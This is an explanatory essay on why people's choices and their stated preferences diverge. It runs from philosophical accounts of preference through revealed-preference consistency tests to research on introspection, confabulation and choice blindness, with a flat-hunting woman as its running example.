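# Why people act on preferences they cannot state, and what this means for finding out what humans value

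## What does it mean to act on a preference you cannot state?

Most people can choose between concrete options, such as two jobs or two dinners, and they choose consistently enough that a friend who has watched them can often guess the next choice. When asked what they want in general, the same people tend to give answers that lack detail, conflict with one another, or don't match what they later do. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have all studied this mismatch. It is a practical problem for anyone who has to find out what other people want, because watching them and asking them can give different results.

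Suppose a woman looking for a flat to rent tells the letting agent that she wants space and quiet. On each of ten trips, the agent shows her several flats at about the same rent. Some are large, quiet and far from the centre, and the others are small, noisy and central. Every time, she ranks a small, noisy, central flat first and applies for it, but somebody else gets it. After the tenth trip, the agent asks why she keeps choosing these flats. She thinks about it and says that she doesn't know, and that she still wants space and quiet.

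A *preference* is a particular person's ranking of one option above another. It is an evaluation rather than a belief about the facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. It belongs to somebody, so it differs from the claim that one flat simply is better than another, and it compares options, which calling a flat "good" does not. A *value* is a general and lasting concern, such as honesty or comfort, that is meant to explain many particular preferences. The agent has plenty of evidence about the woman's preferences but much less about her values. Small size, a central location and noise came together on all ten trips, so her choices fit a love of city streets, a dread of silence or a dislike of cleaning equally well.

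A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in general terms or about a described case. Here, it is what she tells the agent. Her *revealed preference* is the ranking that her actual choices imply. *The gap* is the difference between the preferences her choices reveal and those she can state. In her case, the account she gives does not match her choices, and she has no better one to offer.

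Choices imply a ranking only if they are *consistent*, meaning that a single ranking of the options could have produced them all. If the woman took flat A when B was on offer, and later took B when A was on offer, no strict ranking would fit both choices. Nor would one fit if she chose A over B, B over C and C over A. How often people pass such tests is an empirical question. The woman has not yet taken one, because no flat came up twice, and ten choices from ten separate lists will always fit some ranking. But the agent has noticed that she keeps picking the same kind of flat. If she were tossing a coin between the two kinds, she would pick ten small central flats in a row about once in a thousand tries.

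### A state of mind or a pattern of choice

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a preference is, and the woman's case looks different depending on who is right.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, takes preferences to be total, subjective, comparative evaluations. They are states of mind that, together with beliefs, cause choices. In everyday talk, a person can prefer one thing and do another out of duty. By "total", Hausman means that the person's ranking already takes account of duty and everything else she treats as relevant. Only beliefs and outside constraints, such as the rent she can afford, stay separate. He does not require the ranking to be well thought out. It may rest on a whim, and she may abandon it when she thinks harder.

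On this account, the woman has an evaluation in her mind that ranks the small flat first. She knows the result but cannot say what went into it. Her remark about space and quiet might be a false report of that evaluation, or a true report of only part of it. She may really prefer quieter flats, but something she has not identified may outweigh quiet every time.

The rival account defines preference through choice alone, without reference to a state of mind. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938. The philosopher Francesco Guala recounts in *Preferences* that Samuelson needed just one restriction to recover the standard theory of consumer demand: a person who chooses one batch of goods over a second does not at the same time choose the second over the first. Most economists did not fully adopt his proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Samuelson himself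 may have changed his mind. But the idea still has defenders, including Johanna Thoma, who argues that when economists ascribe a preference to someone, they mean only that the person does choose, or would choose, one option over the other.

If that is right, the woman's preference is the pattern in her choices, and there is no inner ranking that she failed to notice. Her failure to describe the pattern is no odder than a person's failure to describe their own walk. Saying "space and quiet" is one more thing she does, in a different setting, and the mismatch between what she says and what she chooses needs explaining.

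The main difficulty for the pattern account is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In Guala's example, two men both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it best. Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio, but he believes, wrongly in one version of the story, that it is closed. The men behave the same way despite having opposite preferences. An observer who knew what each man believed could tell them apart, but would then be relying on the kind of mental state that the account was meant to remove. Thoma's answer is to describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that Pizza Vesuvio was never one of Tony's options. This works, but Tony and Vincent no longer count as making the same choice, and nobody can tell what either of them chose just by watching which restaurant he enters. Hausman adds that a claim about what someone *would* choose is a prediction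 rather than a choice, and that it rests on attributing to the person some present disposition to choose that way if they believed they had the option.

The mental account also has a problem with context. Whether a person prefers coffee to tea depends on the hour, how they slept and whether they have a nervous morning ahead. To get rankings that hold in every context, a theorist has to specify the options in full detail, and Thoma doubts that anyone has evaluations of such detailed options in their head. Hausman grants this but replies that actual choices are no more detailed. Seeing the woman choose between flats ten times does not tell us what she would do on a day when she had a migraine. He treats the context-free ranking as an idealisation that is good enough when the context stays roughly fixed.

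Guala rejects both accounts and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes, much as "force" in physics covers several kinds of force. A committee can have preferences in this sense. It may pick the same sort of candidate year after year although no member holds the ranking that its votes imply. A steady pattern in one person's choices, such as the woman's, might likewise come from several processes with no single evaluation behind them. The pizzeria case contradicts the strong form of Samuelson's programme, in which preferences simply are choices. It is still possible to hold the weaker claim that choices are evidence of preferences, which is all that the term "revealed preference" needs, but this claim leaves open what those preferences are.

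### Weak will, missing facts and changed minds

Several more familiar conditions also make people's words and actions diverge, and they need different remedies.

Weakness of will is knowing what you want and failing to do it. A smoker who means to quit can say exactly what they want and lights the next cigarette anyway. The usual signs are regret and attempts at self-restraint, such as leaving the packet with a friend. The woman shows neither. She has never asked the agent to keep central flats off the list. (Hausman's definition makes weakness of will awkward to describe, because a total ranking already includes the craving. The smoker's conflict then has to lie between the total ranking and a narrower judgement, for example about health. Even so, the smoker can name both sides of it, and the woman can name only one.)

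Ignorance of facts would also produce her behaviour. Suppose all ten viewings were at eleven in the morning, when the bars were shut. She might then be choosing the central flats because she believes they are quiet, and her stated preference would be accurate. Tony at the pizzeria is in the same position, since he could tell anyone who asked which restaurant he prefers. The remedy is to supply the missing fact. If she goes back at midnight, hears the street and still puts the flat first, ignorance of the noise doesn't explain her choice.

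Or she may have wanted space and quiet when she first met the agent, then changed her mind after seeing the city centre. Each report would then be true when she gave it, and if asked again, she would give an answer that matched her choices. But she still gives the old answer after the tenth trip, which rules out a simple change of mind. It is harder to rule out that the viewings are changing her taste while her description of herself lags some months behind. In that case, the gap between her words and her choices is real but temporary.

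### Two flats and two values

A woman who has visited two flats can easily say which she prefers. But if asked whether comfort matters more to her than belonging, she doesn't know how to answer, even though the flats presumably differ in just these respects.

People seem to know their own preferences less well as questions get broader. *Preferences are confusing*, a post on an internet forum, argues this from ordinary experience. People who put steamed broccoli in their mouths know at once whether they like it, because the feedback is immediate, it has few dimensions, and they have eaten many foods before. It is harder for them to tell whether they like their job, because they have had few jobs, the signs take months to read, and tiredness they blame on the work may come from mould in the apartment. The post offers no data, but the differences it lists are real, and most of them apply even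 more strongly to comfort and belonging than to a job. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar observation in a 2022 blog post, *Why We Don’t Know What We Want*, that people find it hard to say which of two general, lasting values matters more to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three cases in which a person fails to rank two things. In the first, the missing ranking can be resolved in exactly one way, because the person has a complete ranking and could discover it by observation or reflection. In the second, it can be resolved in several ways, and which one the person will settle on is not determined beforehand. In the third, it cannot be resolved, because the person cannot compare the two kinds of advantage, as in the entry's example of a choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. An observer could not tell these cases apart, because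 the woman would shrug in all three.

Part of her difficulty may lie in the question. "Comfort or belonging?" leaves out how much of each. She would easily give up a slightly warmer bedroom to keep seeing her friends, or accept a slightly duller social life to avoid sleeping in the cold. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Want?*, asked questions that did specify amounts. They surveyed 3,351 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about trade-offs between modest improvements in 126 aspects of life, including financial security, physical health and a sense of connection with other people. The respondents made over a million choices, so people can compare very broad goods when someone fixes the amounts. Their answers do not show that they had a ranking beforehand, since people can also produce an answer on the spot.

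### Three explanations

Hanson (2003) had already taken up a form of this question in July 2003 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in the far future of technology. The thread was titled "Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?", and the puzzle is that one might expect people to know what they want without having to search for it. Hanson named two classic tests of what people "really" want: what makes them happy, and what they would choose if someone briefly and privately gave them good evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, thought neither test was adequate. He argued that people say altruism is the most important part of them, and he saw no reason for a friend to contradict them. Hanson answered that there is "an element of definition or choice" in declaring which of a contradictory person's preferences are the real ones. Three days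 later, in *The End of Hypocrisy?*, Hanson (2003) complained that the thread had bogged down over what the word "want" should mean.

One way past this problem is to ask what the woman would choose and say under different conditions. Three explanations of the gap lead to different predictions.

Her choices may not reflect any definite underlying preference. Her preferences would then be *constructed*, meaning that she forms them while choosing or answering instead of looking them up in a stored ranking. She would keep choosing central flats because something about the viewings repeatedly sways her toward them, and say "space and quiet" because that came to mind when an agent asked.

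She may also have a reason she would rather not admit. Perhaps she wants an address that will impress her colleagues, or she is lonely. If she hides this from herself despite the evidence available to her, that is *self-deception*. If she knows it but gives the agent a more respectable reason because of social pressure, that is what the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*.

The remaining possibility is that the preference is real and innocent but hard to put into words. She may be responding to how people stop and talk on certain streets, without having a phrase for it. Her grasp of what she likes would then be *tacit knowledge*, which people show by doing something but cannot spell out, as with riding a bicycle.

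| What the agent does | Nothing definite underneath | True but unwelcome | Real but hard to word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the choice, with the flats in a new order or different company | Her ranking drifts | It holds, except perhaps when someone she wants to impress is watching | It holds |
| Rewords the question | Her answer moves with the wording | It stays flattering until the wording makes the admission cheaper | It stays thin in general terms and improves when the agent offers concrete comparisons |
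| Makes honesty safe | No consistent change | Her answer moves towards her choices, if she was misleading other people | No change, since she was already being candid |
| Shows her an accurate description of her own pattern | She accepts it about as readily as a false one | She resists it or explains it away | She recognises it and picks it out from false ones |

The predictions are least certain for self-deception. A promise of anonymity removes the audience for preference falsification, but a woman who has deceived herself will give the same flattering answer in private, which makes her hard to tell apart from someone who lacks the words. Only the last row distinguishes the two, by her reaction to a description that the agent must first get right. Several explanations can also apply to the same woman. She could be hiding her loneliness from herself, have no words for the streets she likes,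 and be making up her view on balconies as she goes along.

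## How consistent are people's choices?

The woman's ten lists had no flat in common, so her consistency could not be tested. A test needs sets of options that overlap, and economists usually create the overlap by changing prices. If a shopper could afford yesterday's basket today but buys a different one, the observer learns that she prefers today's basket to yesterday's.

### Two days of shopping

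Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on apples and bread. On day 1, an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she spends all 10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. On day 2, the prices are swapped, and she spends all 10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. The second basket would have cost only 8 on day 1, so she could have bought it and had 2 left for more food. If she prefers more food to less, she must like the first basket better, since she chose it instead. But the first basket would have cost only 8 on day 2, so by the same reasoning she must like the second one better, and no ranking of the baskets can fit both choices.

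Now suppose she buys 4 apples and 3 loaves on day 1, and 3 apples and 4 loaves on day 2. Each basket would have cost 11 on the other day, which is more than she had. She never chose one basket when she could afford the other, so her choices don't conflict.

| Basket | Cost on day 1 | Cost on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 loaves (bought on day 1) | 10 | 8 |
| 4 apples, 2 loaves (bought on day 2) | 8 | 10 |
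| 4 apples, 3 loaves (bought on day 1) | 10 | 11 |
| 3 apples, 4 loaves (bought on day 2) | 11 | 10 |

The general rule behind the example is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. A person who buys basket A when basket B costs no more reveals a preference for A over B. If the person also reveals a preference for B over C, the two choices form a chain that ranks A above C. The axiom requires that a person whose choices rank A above C, directly or through a chain, never buys C when A is cheaper. It allows them to buy C when the two cost the same, because they may like both equally.

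The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, in effect, this one rule is enough to tell whether a utility function can fit a person's purchases. A utility function gives every basket a number, and it fits if each basket the person bought scores at least as high as anything else they could have afforded at the time. In the modern form of Afriat's theorem, if a finite set of purchases made at known prices obeys the axiom, some utility function fits them all. If the purchases break the axiom, no function that counts more food as better will fit. The axiom allows almost any taste, including that of a shopper who spends everything on bread every day.

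### Scores in large experiments

A single contradiction is enough to fail the axiom, so economists also measure how badly a person fails. Afriat's *efficiency index* is the fraction to which they must shrink all of a person's budgets to remove the contradictions. In the failing example, both budgets must fall from 10 to 8, because with anything more than 8 the shopper could still have afforded the other day's basket. Her index is 0.8, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. A trader could also make 4 in all at her expense by buying each basket for 8 on the day she passes it up and selling it to her for 10 on the day she wants it.

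In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested the consistency of choices made by 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that changed each round. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. Participants were in effect shopping for two goods, money if blue came up and money if red came up. After the last round, the computer drew one of the 25 rounds and paid participants what they had earned in it, at four points to the euro.

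The average score was 0.881. Choi and colleagues found no contradictions in the choices of 22.8% of participants, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close enough to consistent. They also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random. These averaged 0.659, and all of them broke the axiom. The average real participant's score was about two thirds of the way from the random average to perfect consistency.

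The share of people who satisfy the axiom varies widely between experiments. In *FOR LOVE OR REWARD?*, an experiment on giving, 91% of participants satisfied it when playing with their parents and 89% when playing with strangers. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, nobody did. But people who fail this strict test are still far from choosing at random. The median participant in the second experiment had 59 violations, compared with more than 4,500 for simulated random choosers.

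Choi and colleagues compared households with similar income, education and family structure. They found that households had 15 to 19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the consistency score of the person who managed their finances. They took this as evidence that consistency is a general skill that carries over from the laboratory to the rest of life.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, checked this more directly. They had two years of purchase records for 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and gave the same people 22 choices much like the Dutch ones. The average consistency score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 for meat and vegetables in the shop. But the two scores were uncorrelated, so a person's consistency in one setting did not help predict their consistency in the other. The Dutch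 experiment may still have measured something that wealth depends on, but it is hard to call that a general ability to choose consistently.

The supermarket scores are also weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. Chen and colleagues kept each customer's monthly budgets fixed and shuffled how the customer had split the money between meat and vegetables, up to 10,000 times per person, so January's split might be applied to June's budget. They counted a person as approximately maximising a utility function if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real one. By this standard, 77% of people qualified in the experiment but only 23% in the shop. For the other shoppers, at least 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real one, so a high score is little evidence that they were weighing up prices. Chen and colleagues conclude that choices were more random in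 the shop than in the experiment.

Some of the apparent inconsistency may be sensible. In spring, the customers' tastes shifted from meat towards vegetables, perhaps because the vegetables were fresher. An economist who treats a kilo of vegetables as the same good all year will record some of these purchases as contradictions. Context matters here too, because two choices conflict only if the observer is right to treat the options as the same.

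### The same question three times in a row

The simplest way to hold the options fixed is to repeat the question. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries, each of which paid out on the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part, the students answered the same question several times, with others in between, and were not told it would be repeated. In a later part, they answered the same question three times in a row and knew it would be repeated.

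When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the changes were on questions that Agranov and Ortoleva had designed to be hard. In one hard question, students chose between a lottery that paid 38 tokens on three faces of a four-sided die and 77 on the fourth, and one that paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. On easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, at most 6% of students changed their answer, whether the repeats were far apart or in a row.

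Carelessness does not explain this well. A careless student might misjudge a hard question once, but has no obvious reason to switch when the identical question appears again seconds later. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who switched said they did it on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. When offered the option of having a computer flip a coin to choose for them, 29% of the students took it at least once, although it cost a token. Larger stakes made little difference. In a separate run of one hard question with the prizes multiplied by ten, half the participants still switched.

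Exact indifference is unlikely to explain these choices. A person can pick either of two tied lotteries without contradiction, but exact ties should be rare, and a small change in one of the prizes should break them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, fixed one option, varied the other in steps, and let people randomise at every step. Most people randomised in most questions, over very wide ranges. Someone who is exactly indifferent between a coin toss for $20 and a sure $7 cannot also be indifferent between the coin toss and a sure $9, because $9 is better than $7.

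More plausibly, many people prefer a mixture to either option on its own. Since only one randomly drawn round counted for payment, a student who chose the first lottery once and the second lottery twice had in effect built a one-in-three chance of the first. The student may have wanted that mixture, in which case the changing answers reflect a stable preference. Agranov and Ortoleva favour this explanation for the 61% of students who switched in both parts but never when one lottery was plainly worse than the other. They acknowledge that it depends on people's tastes staying the same between a question and its immediate repeat.

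The results of the two kinds of experiment are compatible. People choose consistently when one option is clearly better for them and inconsistently when the options are nearly equal, but inconsistency between nearly equal options barely lowers the efficiency index. The woman's ten choices look consistent, since she chose the same kind of flat each time. If the agent repeated a list and she switched between two small, noisy, central flats, that would be no reason to doubt that she prefers such flats to large, quiet ones in the suburbs.

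### What a passing score leaves open

Afriat's theorem guarantees that at least one ranking fits a consistent set of choices, but more than one may fit. The shopper who passed bought 4 apples and 3 loaves on day 1, and 3 apples and 4 loaves on day 2. Suppose we score a basket of *a* apples and *b* loaves by whichever is smaller, *a* + 2*b* or 2*a* + *b* + 1. On day 1 she could only afford baskets with *a* + 2*b* at 10 or less, so none scored above 10, and the one she bought scored exactly 10. On day 2 she could only afford baskets with 2*a* + *b* at 10 or less, so none scored above 11, and the one she bought scored exactly 11. The formula therefore fits both choices, and it ranks the second basket higher. If we add the 1 to *a* + 2*b* instead, the formula still fits both choices but ranks the first basket higher, so we can't tell from these two purchases which basket she prefers.

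More choices at more prices would narrow the range of functions that fit, but no finite number of choices would narrow it to one. Even a function that fitted perfectly might not correspond to anything in her head. She may have a rule of buying seven items and one more of whatever is cheaper. This rule produces exactly the baskets she bought, and she can follow it without comparing baskets.

In the experiments, too, a participant who always puts equal points in the two accounts gets a perfect score for consistency. One person might do this out of extreme caution, because it guarantees the same payment whichever account the computer picks, and another because it saves thinking. Choi and colleagues say in a footnote that people may cope with a complex problem by adopting a simple rule, and that the ranking their choices reveal may then not be their true one. Chen and colleagues found signs of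 such rules in their second experiment, where about a quarter of participants regularly chose near the middle of the scale when the two prices were similar. Participants who did this when dividing money between two risky accounts were more than twice as likely to do it when sharing money with a stranger.

People can also get a perfect score with choices that hardly anyone would defend. A participant who puts every point in the blue account in every round is perfectly consistent. But blue and red are equally likely to pay, and in many rounds a point in blue costs more than a point in red. In those rounds, choosing red instead would give the participant the same chance of a larger payment. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues copied each person's choices with the colours swapped, then scored the original and the copy together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Consistency is therefore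 weak evidence that people are getting what they want. It also doesn't show that they had a ranking beforehand, since people can respond sensibly to price changes even when an arbitrary number has set their starting point.

### Can a pattern explain a choice?

If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, it seems useless for explaining those choices. "She took the central flat because she prefers central flats" would mean that she took it because she takes flats like it. Critics of revealed preference, including Hausman, have raised this objection. Some defenders of the theory have accepted it and said that the theory is only for prediction.

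In *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that they gave in too early. She treats a revealed preference as a disposition, a simple rule that leads a person to choose the same way in the same type of situation. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated housing. Two groups, cats and dogs, live on a grid. Each animal stays where it is if the share of its own kind among its neighbours meets a threshold. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square where the share does. When the groups are about equal in size, the grid ends up segregated if the threshold is above one third, but not if it is below.

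The threshold describes only what the animals do. One dog may dislike cats, while another may enjoy mixed company so long as it isn't badly outnumbered. If both move at the same threshold, swapping their motives changes nothing on the grid, but changing the threshold can change the whole city. Vredenburgh concludes that, if a cause is something that makes a difference to the outcome, the disposition to move at that threshold causes the segregation and explains it better than the motives would. She thinks such explanations also work well where surroundings leave people little room to choose, as when competition forces a firm to maximise profit whatever its managers want.

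This answers the charge that revealed preferences can never explain anything. But it works best for the behaviour of crowds. Vredenburgh grants that a psychological explanation is often better for one person's particular choice, partly because it can cover options new to that person. Motives also matter for crowds once conditions change. Suppose the dogs in one city move out because they dislike cats, and the dogs in another because they can't understand them. Both cities have the same threshold and the same segregation. Language lessons might lower the threshold in the second city but would probably do nothing in the first, and nobody could predict that difference from the threshold alone.

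The letting agent has the same difficulty with a single client. He can predict from her past choices that she will pick a small, noisy, central flat from the eleventh list. But if a quiet central flat comes up at the same rent, he needs to know whether she has been choosing the noise or putting up with it.

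## How well can people report what drives their choices?

The agent's simplest option is to ask the woman whether she likes the noise or puts up with it. But she might not know which flat she prefers. She might know which one she prefers but not which of its features drew her to it, such as its size, street or noise. Or she might know that the street attracted her but not which general value it serves, such as belonging or status. Most experiments on self-knowledge test whether people know which features influenced them, and the results seem at first to contradict one another.

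### Four pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, brought together the best-known evidence that people are wrong about what influences them. In one of their own studies, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have made a difference.

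In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had memorised "ocean" with "moon" were expected to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

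People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The scene moved both groups equally, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the scene's impact.

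Many of the people who denied an influence may have been right. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 passers-by would still have picked the right-hand pair, and they would be right to deny that position moved them. Likewise, about half of the students who gave the expected word would have given it without the cue. A reader of Yvain's blog post *the limits of introspection* complained that Yvain, in summarizing such studies, never says whether enough people noticed an influence to account for its effect. Nisbett and Wilson made this kind of comparison for the word pairs. When they asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But for some words no student reported an influence, and for at least one word more than twice as many students reported an influence as were actually influenced, so those who reported one may have been guessing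 too.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the study used situations in which the researchers expected people to be wrong. However, the researchers' own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the people's reports. Identical stockings are also an odd test of people's reasons, because they give nobody a reason to choose one pair over another. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may correctly report that the last pair seemed finer to her without being able to observe what made it seem so.

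The error is harder to dismiss when more is at stake. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more witnesses there are to an emergency, the less likely any one of them is to help. They asked their subjects subtly, directly, tactfully and bluntly whether the other people had influenced them, and the subjects kept saying no. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people have an obvious motive to deny this influence, but people who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would have no effect.

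### Explaining oneself as an outsider would

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. They give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, come up with a sensible answer, and checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. A stranger could have given the same explanation without that check. On this view, people are often right about why they chose something, but only when the true cause happens to be plausible.

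Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, said how such details would affect them.

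For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The outsiders' guesses were about as accurate, at 0.98. For how much the women liked the applicant, the correlation for their reports was −0.31, and for her sympathy and flexibility it was close to zero. The outsiders were about equally inaccurate on these three ratings. On all four ratings, the women's reports closely resembled the outsiders' guesses, which suggests that both came from the same general theories.

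But each of these correlations compares just five pairs of averages, one for each detail. Averages cannot show whether a woman who reacted unusually to the spilled coffee knew that she had. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report.

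If people explain their preferences with whatever sounds plausible, asking them to explain a preference could also change it. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several jams. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with trained experts' ratings than those of students who simply tasted. The usual explanation is that the students who gave reasons focused on qualities that were easy to name and then rated the jams to match. Students may enjoy a jam that experts rate poorly, so the result doesn't show that they misjudged their own taste. But it does suggest that the agent may get a different ranking if he asks the woman for her reasons before she ranks the flats.

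### Explaining the wrong photograph

Nisbett and Wilson could show that the reasons a group gave were wrong, but rarely that any one person's were. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test individuals. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table so that the participant could explain the choice. On three of 15 rounds, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other woman behind each photograph, and gave the participant the face they had rejected.

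The 120 participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants did no better when the two faces looked very different. Most went on to explain why they had chosen the face in front of them, and independent raters judged these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. A few gave a reason that fit only the face they had actually picked, such as saying they chose a solemn woman because she smiled.

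Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*. People can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, and neither their confidence nor the amount of detail reveals this. The effect does not show that people's reasons for their real choices are usually wrong.

It is also unclear how many swaps participants really missed, since nobody had told them to watch for swaps and contradicting a researcher is awkward. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people report swaps more readily when they have reason to think the experimenter makes mistakes. Partway through a computer version of the task, a fake Windows error appeared, and an actor playing the researcher fixed it either confidently or helplessly. On the next swap, 44% of participants who had seen the helpless researcher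 reported the mistake, compared with 11% of those who had seen the confident one. The difference had shrunk by the last swap, and participants still did not report most swaps. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when researchers interviewed people about how they had made the choice.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) goes further and argues that people usually do notice. In its first experiment, 41 participants judged pairs of photographs, and the computer showed them the wrong picture eight times. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. Including these later answers, they identified 92%. Of the ten people who never objected during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were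 part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not report, as pupils tend to when someone is surprised.

Picking out a swap after learning that there were some is easier than noticing it at the time, but 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changes before anyone told them. The task also differed from the original, because participants had to guess which photograph had scored higher in a competition, and eight swaps gave them more chances to become suspicious. The experiment doesn't establish what happened in the original study, but it shows that people's silence is poor evidence that they failed to notice a swap. Many people gave fluent reasons for the other picture even when they knew what they had chosen.

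### A hundred pairs of homes

To test whether the ordinary reasons people give for their choices are true, researchers need an independent measure of what drove those choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) estimated this from the choices themselves. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described in a table by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much they had cared about each feature.

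The standard model of such choices gives every feature a *weight*, which is a number for how much it matters to the person. The value of a home is then

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the home's score on that feature. Suppose the woman has weights of 0.7 for a central location, 0.2 for quiet and 0.1 for space. A flat that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 on these is worth 0.63 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.67 to her. A suburban flat that scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 is worth 0.14 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.40. With these weights, she can want space and quiet, as she says, and still take the central flat every time.

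We cannot work out these weights from her ten lists, because the central flats were always the small and noisy ones. Morris and colleagues varied the features from one pair of homes to the next, so a computer could search for the weights that best fitted each person's choices. They also allowed for people who take shortcuts. Some choose on a single feature, some weight every feature they consider equally, and some only count the features on which each home is better, ignoring by how much. Across the studies, just 40% of participants used the full model. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, and so probably misjudged how well people knew their own methods.

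In two studies of homes, the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86. In a study of real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they chose, it was 0.57. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with one in six expected from guessing.

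Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outsiders, which Nisbett and Wilson had proposed as the test of self-knowledge. Each outsider saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights more accurately. The outsiders' average correlation was still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants therefore knew something that a well-informed observer could not work out from the choices or from general theories. This may have been direct awareness of how they chose, or memories and beliefs about themselves that the outsiders lacked. Morris and colleagues favour direct awareness, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't claim to have proved it. The difference matters little for the agent, since her answer would be worth having in either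 case.

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made.

Morris and colleagues' findings do not show that people can report their reasons equally well when they walk round a flat. The table listed every feature that could matter, and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. They did not have to discover that position or a memorised word was influencing them. The researchers think that people may be less aware of features that nobody has pointed out. Their findings are compatible with the stocking study if people know roughly how much they care about the features they are considering but fail to notice influences they would never count as reasons. *People confabulate with high confidence*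 also tries to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. According to its full title, people give false explanations when their decisions have only weak support inside the mind, which would fit a choice between identical stockings.

Accuracy also varied between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight did not predict how accurate they were. So if the woman tells the agent that she knows herself well, he learns very little about whether to believe her account of the flats.

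### Which flat, and for the sake of what?

There is much less evidence that people are wrong about which option they prefer than about why they prefer it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own evaluations and plans better than an observer does, and deny only that people can see where these evaluations and plans came from. People in the choice blindness experiments pointed to a face without difficulty, and those who judged photographs could usually say later which pictures they had not chosen.

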